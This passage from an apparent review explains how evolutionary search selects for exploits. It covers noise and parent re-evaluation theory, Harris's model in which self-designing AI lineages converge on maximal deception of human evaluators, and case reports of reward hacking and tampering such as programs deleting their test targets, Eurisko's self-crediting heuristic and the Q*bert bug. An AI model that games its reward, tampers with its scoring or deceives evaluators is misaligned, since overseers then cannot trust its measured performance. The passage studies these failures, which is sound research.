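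Its lineage gets many evaluations, though. If ten children inherit the exploit and each is scored once, the probability that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. That child becomes the next parent, and its own ten children have the same 97% chance of including at least one that succeeds.

Ten siblings with the exploit might compete against ten from another lineage, whose better gait adds 10 metres to every evaluation. On average, the better gait adds more than twice as much to the score as the exploit does. But if only the top scorer of the twenty reproduces, and there is no other noise, the lineage with the exploit wins 97% of the time, losing about one round in 35. The riskiest of Goschin and colleagues' dice rules won under strict selection for a similar reason.

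More siblings make even very unreliable exploits hard to lose:

| How often the exploit works | Chance that at least one of 10 carriers scores with it | Chance that at least one of 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |

Mutation does little to prevent this. If it destroys the exploit in a fifth of the offspring, at least one of ten children still succeeds 94% of the time. This calculation assumes that the evaluations are independent. If all ten walkers face the same terrain and the exploit works only on certain terrains, those that inherit it succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success falls back to 30%.

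A fragile solution can therefore belong to a stable lineage. Someone who tests the current champion may see its score collapse, conclude that the original score was luck, and be surprised when a descendant matches that original score in the next round.

### The dispute over re-evaluating parents

The obvious remedy for a stored score is to score the parent again each time it is compared with a child. Ivanova and colleagues did this in their simulations and call it common practice, because it stops one extreme noise event from having a long-lasting effect. The working algorithm in *Learning and evolution* (2023) also evaluates every parent alongside its offspring in each generation. Most mathematical analyses of noisy evolution assume this re-evaluation too.

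In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2025) question the habit of re-evaluating solutions. They found rigorous support for it only in two analyses of ant-colony optimisation, a different search method, and they prove that it does great harm in a standard test case.

The (1+1) EA is a very simple evolutionary algorithm. One parent produces one child by mutation, and the child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. The task is LeadingOnes, in which a candidate is a string of n bits and its score is the number of ones before the first zero. For example, 11101100 scores 3. Before the evaluation, with probability q, noise flips one random bit in the copy that the algorithm scores, while the candidate itself stays the same.

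When the algorithm re-evaluates the parent, it tolerates very little noise. *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018), by Dirk Sudholt, gives an expected running time of order n² times an exponential factor. The exponent grows like qn², where q is the noise level, until it reaches order n. Once q grows faster than (log n)/n², the running time is longer than any polynomial in n.

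When the algorithm keeps the parent's first score, Antipov and Doerr prove that for any q below 1, with mutations that flip exactly one bit, the expected number of iterations is at most

(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)² + 3q / (2(1 − q))

If noise corrupts half of all evaluations, the bound is 6n² + 1.5, or about 60,000 iterations for a string of 100 bits. Without noise, the bound is n². Corrupting a constant share of evaluations therefore multiplies the bound by a constant, whereas re-evaluation would increase the running time enormously. A second theorem gives a running time of order n² when mutation and noise can each flip several bits, provided the noise is sufficiently weaker than the mutation.

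The explanation lies in the mistakes each version can make. Suppose the parent is 11101100 and noise flips the fourth bit during its evaluation. The algorithm sees 11111100 and stores a score of 6 instead of 3. But the parent is only one mutation away from a string whose true score is 6. When mutation flips that same bit and noise does not affect the child's evaluation, the child correctly scores 6 and replaces the parent. This has a probability of at least (1 − q)/n in each iteration, so the false score lasts at most n/(1 − q) iterations on average.

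Re-evaluation can also cause the opposite mistake, replacing a good parent with a worse child. Suppose the parent is 11111110, one bit short of perfect, and noise flips its first bit during a re-evaluation, so that it appears to score 0. A child such as 10111110 then replaces it, and the true score falls from 7 to 1. The parent faces this risk in every iteration, and close to the optimum most mutations produce a worse child.

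Antipov and Doerr compared the version that re-evaluates with the version that keeps its scores. They ran each version 128 times per setting, on strings of 8 to 512 bits, with a limit of 100n² iterations. Noise could flip each bit independently. At an average of 1/n flipped bits per evaluation, the version without re-evaluation took about 0.86n² iterations, the same as with no noise. On 512 bits, the version with re-evaluation never finished within the limit, and its best strings averaged 59% of the maximum score. At an average of one flipped bit per evaluation, their average score fell below 10% of the maximum, while the version without re-evaluation succeeded in all but one run.

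The exception was an extreme case of a stored score persisting. On a string of 256 bits, the algorithm accepted a parent with three zeros in the stretch that its score counted as all ones. Mutation and noise together had to correct all three at once, which has a probability of order 1/n³. With the limit removed, the run finished after 9,148,621 iterations.

This is compatible with the figure of 740 challengers because the assumptions differ. That figure assumes every challenger is only as good as the parent really was, while in LeadingOnes a challenger that deserves the false score is usually easy to reach by mutation. Antipov and Doerr expect their result to extend to other problems under reasonable conditions, roughly that mutation has a higher variance than noise. Language-model agents that improve by a point at a time under 4 points of noise do not obviously meet this condition. *Runtime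 Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise* (2023) gives a second example in their favour. Its algorithm, which collects the best trade-offs between two objectives, performs about as well with noise as without it, but the proof works only if each solution keeps its first score.

Averaging many evaluations does not always help either. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) studies LeadingOnes with noise that flips one bit in every evaluation. The algorithm re-evaluates its parent and needs exponential time if it scores each candidate once. It needs only polynomial time if it averages about n⁴ log n evaluations per candidate, but exponential time again if it averages n⁵ or more.

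More precise scores do harm here because the long-run average is wrong. For ten bits, noise always turns one of the perfect string's ones into a zero, and the string averages 4.5. A string of nine ones and a final zero averages 4.6, because one time in ten the noise turns the zero into a one and the string scores a full 10. With enough evaluations, the algorithm reliably selects the worse string. The final zero behaves like an exploit because it is heritable, raises the average measured score, and takes the string further from the intended aim.

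Neither side of the dispute otherwise deals with exploits. Both assume that the score without noise is exactly what the designer wants, and ask how quickly an algorithm finds the best string despite random errors. The toppling walker scores well every time it is re-evaluated, so it stays in the population whether or not parents are re-evaluated. Re-evaluating parents may even help it by exposing rivals that scored well by luck.

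Scoring an individual repeatedly shows whether it keeps getting the same score, but a consistent score may be neither heritable nor earned by the intended behaviour. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* splits an individual's measurement into its genetic value, permanent effects of its environment and temporary effects. Averaging repeated measurements reduces only the temporary effects. A tree on good soil crops well every year, but its seeds don't inherit the soil. A walker could have the same advantage if the simulator always gave it the same easy terrain. An exploit's effect on the score is part of the genetic value, so repeated scoring measures it more accurately and selection favours the exploit more consistently.

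### The lineage exponent

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models future AI systems that design their own successors and asks which lineages succeed in the long run. People decide how much computing power each system gets for its descendants, and this allocation is the fitness measure.

High fitness doesn't guarantee long-run success even in ordinary evolution. Harris shows this with a known result from biology, the "survival of the flattest", in which a population on a low, broad fitness peak outcompetes one on a tall, narrow peak because mutation tends to push offspring off the narrow peak. In Harris's formula for bell-shaped peaks with two genes, a peak of height 10 that is as wide as the mutations are large supports a growth factor of only 3.8 per generation. A peak of height 5 that is ten times as wide supports 4.5, so its population wins.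 For the same reason, an exploit that needs very exact settings may lose to a lower-scoring one that tolerates mutation better.

Random mutation is a poor description of programs that design their successors, so Harris replaces it with a tree. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various others, and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier program. Let Zₙ(s) be the total amount of descendants that one unit of program n has after s generations. Each generation multiplies this total by the descendants' average fitness. The lineage exponent is the average growth factor per generation in the long run:

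gₙ = the limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows

Suppose one program has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. A second program and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, the first lineage is twice the size of the second. After three, the second has overtaken it, at 3.4 to 3, and after ten it leads by 58 to 3. The lineage exponents are 1 and 1.5. A lucky score is a single large factor whose effect on the exponent disappears in the limit, while a reliably inherited exploit raises the factor in every generation.

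Harris proves several general results, using upper and lower versions of the exponent for lineages whose growth never settles down:

- A descendant's lineage exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes all of the descendant's.
- If the population divides into two groups and one group's lower exponent exceeds the other's upper exponent, its share tends to 100%.
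- A group whose upper exponent is below the lower exponent of the whole population dies out, however many members it has for a while.

The assumptions so far don't guarantee that fitness improves. A line of programs that each design a slightly worse successor satisfies them all, and its fitness can fall to zero. To rule this out, Harris adds a condition called η-locking, under which every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Much like elitism, this prevents the population from losing the fit programs it has found. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any program in the tree can reach or approach, and nearly the whole population ends up close to that value.

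A weaker condition requires only that every program have a probability of at least η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This condition guarantees that the long-run geometric average of fitness stays above η times the maximum, but average fitness can still fluctuate forever. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking can't prevent large numbers of unfit programs from reappearing.

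Harris then separates fitness from benefit to people. If the average benefit at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, expected benefit converges to the average benefit at maximum fitness. That could be high or low, because selection does not act on benefit directly. If a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, expected benefit can be disastrous even while fitness converges to its maximum.

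Suppose fitness in the model is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Programs inherit the parts independently, and any level of one can occur with any level of the other. With locking and bounded fitness, both parts converge to their maximum. Capability doesn't displace deception, because a program with both outcompetes a program with only one. If capability can contribute up to 10 points and deception up to 5, the population's fitness approaches 15, which requires maximum deception.

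Harris concludes that allocating resources by automated, objective criteria instead of human judgement could remove the selection for deceiving people, though not reward hacking in general. The proof holds equally well if the second part is any other exploit, because it assumes only that the parts add together, that programs inherit them independently, and that fitness is bounded. Automated scoring would change which exploits raise fitness, and the population would converge on the maximum of those.

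Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If deception used up resources that a program needed for real work, the population would maximise the total, and the best total might include little deception or a great deal. The theorems also describe only the limit of infinite time, so they give no number of generations to compare with the nine of a two-way tournament. Finally, the model fixes each program's fitness from the start, so it does not cover designers who notice an exploit and change the measure. A lineage that grew fastest under the old measure may have a much lower exponent under the new one.

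## Case reports of evolved creatures, circuits and programs

The calculations so far describe how selection acts on exploits, assuming that exploits arise. Most of the evidence that they do comes from case reports, in which researchers describe what they rewarded, what evolved instead and how they noticed.

Lehman and colleagues compiled the main collection of anecdotes, which they first posted in 2018 and published in *Artificial Life* in 2020. They sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions, whose contributors became co-authors. The chosen anecdotes cover the work of more than 50 researchers and fall into four groups. Two groups are about exploits, and cover fitness measures that rewarded the wrong thing and bugs that evolution exposed. The other two cover legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations and resemblances to biology.

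One well-documented case proves that a kind of exploit exists, and 32 anecdotes can show some of the variety. The anecdotes are not evidence of how often exploits occur, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Selecting striking stories also makes exploits look more common than they are. On the other hand, exploits are underreported. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually present the final, successful experiment as if it had been the only one, so researchers seldom publish the exploits they fixed along the way. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, which seems plausible given how many people had a story to tell, but they also suggest surveying practitioners to measure how common it is.

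### Creatures that fell, stood and somersaulted

Karl Sims hoped to evolve creatures that moved with limbs or like snakes, but he got tall ones that fell over. He scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and some somersaulted to travel farther. Falling was probably easy to evolve because even a small increase in height helps. When a rigid tower of height h tips over, its midpoint moves sideways by about h/2, which is an average speed of h/20 over ten seconds, so each mutation that makes the tower taller raises the score a little. Sims fixed the measure by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that the energy of its initial stance no longer raised its score.

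Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted to evolve creatures that jumped. He first rewarded the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the high scorer was a tall tower that never moved. If weight is evenly spread, the 15 cm jumper raises its centre of gravity from about 7.5 cm to 14.5 cm, so a motionless tower taller than about 29 cm would score higher.

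Krcah then rewarded the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its lowest block never left the ground. Some very tall creatures, however, scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they had a few large blocks, rather like a head, on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the block that had started lowest high into the air. Lehman and colleagues don't say how he closed this second loophole.

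### Tests that accepted the wrong answer

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs, measuring a candidate's fitness by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes left numbers out of order. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. This passed, since an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A test that also checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input would have rejected it. In another project, where the measure limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the measure or forbidding certain behaviour.

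Sometimes a designer blocks one shortcut and leaves another open. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved simulated foragers to study how neural networks lose old knowledge when they learn new things. The networks were rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The researchers chose at random in each generation which objects were edible. If apples had always been edible, for example, evolution could have built that fact into the networks and left them nothing to learn.

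The best networks nevertheless had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. This was suspicious, and closer analysis showed that they were using the order of presentation. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could eat every other object without identifying any of them. Randomising the order solved the problem, because the same rule would then be right only about half the time. This case is close to overfitting, but it is an exploit by the practical test suggested earlier, because a million more objects in alternating order would not have exposed it.

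A fitness measure can also omit a requirement that any expert would take for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as designs described in an earlier paper as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used a standard criterion from geology to infer underground structures from the echoes of explosions. The high-scoring structures were chaotic piles of polyhedral rock, which an expert rejected as absurd.

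### Bugs in the simulator

In the cases above, the simulator or test worked as its designer had specified, but in other cases the program that calculated the score had a bug.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to that cable. The fitness measure favoured low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. The evolved software was braking so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after its highest reading. Zero force meant no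 stress, and therefore a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues note that the episode contributed to early work on using evolution to search for software bugs.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using shorter time steps only for bodies with many cells, which it treated as less stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells, which the simulator moved in long steps. In one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them back up with a force that required no energy from the robot, and the robot moved quickly across the floor by vibrating. The fix was to increase damping on contact with the ground, raise the minimum body size and calculate the time step differently.

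Some of the swimming creatures that Sims evolved twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the physics calculation built up and propelled them through the water. Some of his jumping creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air.

These reports also give some idea of how easily a search can find a bug. Feldt's solutions appeared almost immediately. The robots in the video game NERO consistently evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk up walls. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the search then found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Bugs that are easy to find are overrepresented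 in reports like these, though, because a bug that takes a million generations to find will usually stay hidden.

### Candidates that interfered with their own scoring

Another GenProg experiment rewarded programs for producing output close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once, but when the researchers read the programs, they found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test gave a perfect score whenever those files were missing, so other programs received perfect scores too.

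This exploit differs from those in the theory sections, which help their carriers outscore their siblings. Once the files are gone, every candidate gets the same score, with or without the deleting code. Selection then no longer favours that code, and it no longer favours better programs either.

An older case from outside the collection involves a candidate that took credit only for itself. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) described a program that invented new heuristics, or rules of thumb, by altering existing ones. Eurisko was not a standard evolutionary algorithm, because heuristics guided the alterations, and Lenat himself removed bad heuristics and rewarded good ones about every 12 hours of machine time. But each heuristic had a score of up to 1,000, called its Worth, and Eurisko favored heuristics with higher Worth when choosing which to run, other things being equal.

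One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's group could not see why it scored so high until they monitored it and found that whenever a promising new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so this was difficult to prevent. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not change it. Another heuristic, which held that Eurisko should eliminate all machine-made heuristics, did not need a fix because Eurisko eliminated it early on.

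Eurisko's best-known success also relied on loopholes. In 1981 it designed the winning fleet for a national tournament of *Traveller*, a war game with futuristic ships. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about naval warfare, so this was not an exploit by the definition used here. The organisers were unhappy that such a bizarre fleet had won and could reasonably have disagreed. They changed the rules to remove the loopholes, but Eurisko won again in 1982. Most of its ships were now fast and unarmoured, whereas most of the 1981 fleet had been slow and heavily armoured.

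### Thompson's circuit

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire. The circuits had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 logic cells, with no clock or outside components to measure time. A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. Thompson evolved a population of 50 for 5,000 generations, copying the best circuit unchanged into each new generation, and scored every candidate on the real chip.

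Each evaluation played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency, and added up the circuit's output voltage over each tone. If A is the sum of these readings for the 1 kHz tones and B is the sum for the 10 kHz tones, the fitness measure was

F = |k₁A − k₂B| / 10

A circuit therefore scored well if its output was high for one frequency and low for the other. The constants k₁ and k₂ differed by less than 1%, but that difference prevented an exploit. When they were equal, a useless circuit that passed its input straight to its output scored above zero because of small measurement effects, and the search got stuck there. Luck also played a part, since the best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input and scored above zero only because of noise.

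After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors. Only 32 of its cells affected the result, and some of those had no wired path to the output. They probably influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

Lehman and colleagues describe the circuit as having evolved "to work only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab" and to rely on quirks of one particular chip. Thompson's own measurements are milder:

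- **Temperature:** The chip's case had been at 31.2°C during evolution, give or take 5°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. At 23.5°C and at 43.0°C, its output was wrong for a small fraction of the time on one of the two tones.
- **Position on the chip:** When Thompson moved the final population to another region of the same chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

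The circuit did distinguish the tones, so it was not an exploit. It was somewhat fragile, but the population still contained the variation needed to adapt. Its performance also dropped on a second chip of the same model. Chips of the same model differ in ways that affect such circuits. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of one modern model, and it ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%.

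Thompson proposed scoring each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that it could no longer depend on one set of conditions. He later built a controlled environment for this, which he called the Evolvatron.

*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports evolved circuits that met a frequency target by exploiting aliasing, in which a fast signal looks like a slower one because the measuring device samples it too rarely. The circuits were also sensitive to temperature and to the particular piece of silicon.

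### Robust and fragile within the test

Most of the reports don't include results from rescoring the same candidate, so the following classification is based mainly on how each exploit worked.

| Case | Score if the same test is repeated | Change that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | High | Let the creature settle first |
| Krcah's towers | High | Score the lowest block |
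| Krcah's somersaulting poles | High | None reported |
| GenProg's empty list | High | Check for the same numbers as in the input |
| Alternating foragers | High | Present objects in random order |
| Vibrating robots | High | Use shorter time steps |
| Feldt's aircraft | Unclear | Correct the force calculation |
| Deleted target files | High while the files are missing | Restore the files before each test |
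| Eurisko's H59 | High | Protect the list of discoverers |
| Thompson's circuit | High at similar temperatures | Move it, or heat or cool the chip |

Re-evaluation would therefore have caught few of these cases, and perhaps none. The vibrating robots would have vibrated just as well in a second evaluation. The case of Feldt's aircraft is less clear because the simulator only sometimes estimated the force as zero, and Lehman and colleagues don't say whether the same software succeeded every time.

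Few cases are clearly fragile. One is the evolved Q*bert player, which could trigger its scoring bug only some of the time. Another is an oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved with the fitness measure 1/|f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n is the measured one. Their best circuit reached the maximum score, but when they kept measuring, its frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. Under this formula, the circuit scores 1 when it is 1 Hz off and 0.01 when it is 100 Hz off, so its maximum score was at least partly luck.

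Unreliable exploits may seem scarce because they are underreported. They are easy to mistake for luck and forget, whereas a creature that somersaults in every replay is hard to ignore and makes a good story.

### What the reports say about inheritance

Case reports usually describe the first surprise and the final creature, with little about the generations in between. None of those above records what share of the population carried an exploit in each generation, so they can't be used to test the prediction that a reliable exploit takes over within about ten generations. Even a sudden jump in scores is poor evidence of a takeover. When GenProg's target files disappeared, perfect scores spread through the population as if every program had inherited the same exploit, although inheritance didn't cause the spread.

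The collection does explain how one trait spread through its effect on offspring. Researchers who evolved computer programs found that the programs kept growing until the search became extremely slow, and that much of the added code did nothing. This code didn't raise a program's score, so individual scores alone couldn't explain why it spread. It made random changes less likely to alter code that mattered, so a program's offspring were more often as good as their parent.

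Krcah traced the ancestry of one of his swimmers, which had a small fin on its back with no obvious purpose. The fin began as a large random block that was added very early in the creature's evolution and later got in the way of swimming. Mutation in Krcah's system could not remove a body part, so over the generations the block shrank to the smallest permitted size and moved to where it did the least harm. Someone who saw only the final swimmer could easily have mistaken the fin for a useful adaptation.

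## Experiments on evolved game players and robot controllers

Case reports rarely include a second test of the winning candidate, but researchers who evolve game players and simulated robots often test the finished controller many times from slightly different starting conditions. Their results can therefore show how much a high score depended on luck.

### The Q*bert bug

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks to play eight Atari games. One was Q*bert, in which the player hops between platforms while enemies give chase. Each policy, meaning a network that chooses the player's moves, had about 1.7 million weights. The search method was an evolution strategy, which keeps one central policy instead of a population. A round went like this:

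1. Make 798 offspring, each by adding random noise to every weight of the current policy.
2. Let each offspring play one game.
3. Rank the offspring by score and discard all but the top 50.
4. Form the next policy as a weighted mean of those 50.

In the mean, the offspring ranked i-th has a weight proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(i), so the best counts for 8.2%, the tenth for 3.4% and the fiftieth for 0.02%. A score affects the weight only through its rank, so leading by a million points gives an offspring no more weight than leading by ten.

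The researchers ran the search three times per game, each time for ten hours on 400 processors, and then had each final policy play 30 test games. A policy always made the move with the highest output, so its choices were not random. The test games differed because each began with a varying number of idle steps, up to 30.

The search found two odd ways to score at Q*bert. In one, the player collects some points, then stops advancing through the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows. The player loses a life, but the kill earns enough points to win the life back, and the player repeats the cycle. This breaks no rule of the game, so it is an exploit only if the designer wanted the levels completed.

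The other was a bug in the game. The player finishes the first level and then hops about in what looks like a random pattern. The platforms blink and the score climbs to nearly a million by the time limit, but the game never moves on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happens.

The same policy failed to trigger the bug in 22 of its 30 test games, which explains why the run's standard deviation (433,050 points) was larger than its mean (263,242). Both figures are close to what would result if the eight successful games scored about 970,000 each and the other 22 about 6,500, so probably no game scored near the mean.

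The final policies of the other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points. At a checkpoint within the first fifth of training, each of the three runs had a policy whose score did not vary across its 30 test games, so the erratic policy descended from a consistent one.

### How one game per offspring could select the bug

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not trace which offspring triggered the bug in which round, so the following account is an inference from their algorithm and the final tests.

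When each offspring plays only one game, a score of a million could come from an offspring that scores it every time or from one that does so in 27% of games. If all 798 offspring inherited the bug at that lower reliability, about 213 would trigger it in each round, more than four times the number needed to fill the top 50 places. If only a quarter inherited it, about 53 would still trigger it. This is the earlier point about repeated trials by siblings, applied to a much larger number of offspring.

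Averaging several games per offspring would not have solved the problem. The policy's average score was about 16 times that of the next-best run, so even a perfect estimate of the average would have favoured it. Ranking by median score probably would have ruled it out, because most of its games went badly.

If only the top scorer reproduced, the first offspring to trigger the bug would become the next parent, with all its weights intact. Because the algorithm instead averages 50 parents, that offspring contributes only 8.2% of its mutation, and the other 49 contribute changes that mostly have nothing to do with the bug. Random changes to 1.7 million weights point in almost unrelated directions, so they largely fail to reinforce one another. With these rank weights, the new policy ends up only about a fifth as far from the old one as each offspring was.

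A bug found by a single unusual offspring would therefore usually be lost in the average. It is much more likely to persist if many nearby networks can trigger it. Once 27 of the top 50 offspring owe their places to the bug, they hold 87% of the weight in the mean. Selection also depends on the offspring's scores, while the policy that continues the lineage is always an average that was not itself selected.

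More rounds might have produced offspring that triggered the bug reliably. A mutation could, for example, have doubled an offspring's chance of triggering it from 27% to 54%. This is a guess, because the run ended when it ran out of time.

### Tolerating changed weights and changed starts

In a 2017 paper, Joel Lehman, Jay Chen, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley gave some reason to expect evolution strategies to produce robust policies. They argued that these methods optimise the performance of a whole group of slightly altered networks. The search therefore tends to move away from weights that work only at exact values and towards weights that tolerate small changes. They left open whether such a policy would also tolerate noise in its environment.

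Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that on some games even the best policies did not perform reliably from different starting conditions. Their best policy for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, averaged 106 points with a standard deviation of 158, and from some starting conditions it lost almost at once. These results count against assuming that a policy that tolerates changes to its weights will also tolerate different starting conditions. However, they did not measure how well the same policies tolerated changes to their weights, so they did not show that any one policy had the first kind of robustness without the second.

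The selection rule may be part of the reason. Each round tests 798 sets of weights, each from only one starting condition. Because only the top 50 count, a policy that succeeds in as few as 6% of games can still fill all 50 places. Goschin and colleagues' dice players became reckless under strict selection for much the same reason.

For a partial comparison, Chrabaszcz and colleagues also re-implemented an evolution strategy from OpenAI that uses the ranks of all the offspring, including the bad ones. They paired the two methods' final policies by game and by order of mean score. The policy from the top-50 method varied more across test games in 18 of the 24 pairs and less in five, and one pair tied. On Q*bert, the three OpenAI-style policies did not vary at all, and none found the bug. The two methods also differ in other ways, including how they update the weights, so the selection rule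 may not be the cause of these differences.

### Lucky candidates in archives

MAP-Elites keeps the best performer in each cell of a grid of behaviours, so an agent can win a cell by luck if either its performance or its behaviour is mismeasured. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for different ways for a robot to walk. A sensor glitch can make a slow walker look like the fastest in its cell, or put a walker in the wrong cell. If the sensor records a four-legged walker as using only three legs, that walker takes over the three-legged cell, and no genuine three-legged walker can match its speed.

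The misplaced walker's speed is real, so measuring its speed again would not remove it. Removing it requires measuring its gait again as well. If the sensor misreads one four-legged walker in a thousand, a run that evaluates a million of them will put a thousand in the wrong cells.

A candidate with a lucky score keeps its cell for the same reason that a lucky parent with a stored score survives. Each new occupant usually has to be luckier than the last, so the recorded scores rise towards values that no candidate can repeat.

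Researchers call the archive that the algorithm returns "illusory". To correct it, they test every candidate many times, move each to the cell that matches its average behaviour, and keep the candidate with the highest average score in each cell. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, did this for three simulated robots, with 1,024 tests per candidate and ten runs of each method. The table gives the median quality of the corrected archives. Each of the 1,024 cells can add between 0 and 1 to an archive's quality, so empty cells and poor performers both lower it.

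| Robot | One evaluation per candidate | Average of 32 evaluations | Best version of ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointed arm | 506 | 534 | 722 |
| Four-legged robot | 118 | 307 | 766 |
| Two-legged walker | 67 | 169 | 248 |

Averaging 32 evaluations improved the archive's quality by only about 5% on the arm, where the researchers added noise to the measurements, but more than doubled it on the legged robots, whose starting joint positions and speeds varied.

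Grillotti and colleagues also measured how reliably candidates behaved by adding up, over all cells, the probability that a cell's candidate would land in that cell again when retested. A full archive of perfectly repeatable candidates would score 1,024. For the four-legged robot, ordinary MAP-Elites scored only 13 even after correction, and averaging raised this only to 33. Averaging gives a better estimate of a candidate's mean behaviour, but it does not favour candidates that do the same thing every time.

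The proposed method, ARIA, favours solutions whose behaviour is repeatable. It takes a finished archive and improves each candidate with an evolution strategy that ranks offspring first by whether they land in the right cell and then by fitness. Starting from a MAP-Elites archive, it raised the four-legged robot's total to 454. The averaging method could also use about 430 million evaluations, so extra computation does not explain the difference. ARIA makes behaviour more repeatable but does not directly reduce variation in the fitness score.

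More repeatable behavior can mean lower performance. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) gives the example of robots that walk reliably at 90% of the top speed, while faster ones are more likely to fall. Neither is better in general, so the designer has to decide how much speed to give up for a lower risk of falling.

Testing every candidate many times also leaves fewer evaluations for new ones. Flageat and colleagues compared several ways of dividing a budget of 1,024 evaluations per round. Averaging 32 evaluations per candidate left room for only 32 new candidates and explored poorly on harder tasks such as the four-legged robot. They add that averaging can discard fragile candidates that would have been useful steps towards better ones. Another method retests the entire archive in every round. This was impossible for two of the robots, because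 retesting two candidates in each of 1,024 cells would have taken twice the budget.

The paper's own method, Extract-ME, spends a quarter of its evaluations on retesting candidates already in the archive. It removes a candidate from its cell, tests it again and combines the new result with the earlier ones. The candidate then competes for a place as a new one would. Each cell can hold up to eight candidates, including its occupant, so another can take over if the occupant turns out to belong in a different cell. Over ten runs per task, Extract-ME did at least as well as the best competing method on every task and beat all of them on the four-legged robot, while ordinary MAP-Elites was among the worst on every task. Adding the same kind of retesting to another archive method improved its results on three more robot tasks without extra evaluations.

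None of these corrections would remove the toppling walker, which does the same thing in every test.

### Archives and reward tampering

An archive might still help against exploits if it keeps candidates that do the intended task alongside those that cheat. Nilsen's master's thesis, *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation* (2021), tested this in two small grid worlds where an agent can interfere with its own reward. A second score, hidden from the evolved agents, measured how well they did the intended task.

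In the first world, the agent should push a diamond into a goal area. Rocks in that area reduce the score, but stepping on a switch makes them increase it instead. An agent that behaves properly can earn 93 points, while one that flips the switch and then pushes everything in can earn up to 300. Nilsen ran each algorithm ten times for a million evaluations. NEAT, which selects for fitness while protecting networks with unusual structures, ended with no agent above zero on the hidden score. MAP-Elites and a related method, novelty search with local competition, kept an agent with the perfect hidden score of 93 in all ten runs. These two methods sorted agents by where the diamond and rocks ended up, so an agent that behaved properly did not have to compete with every agent that exploited the switch.

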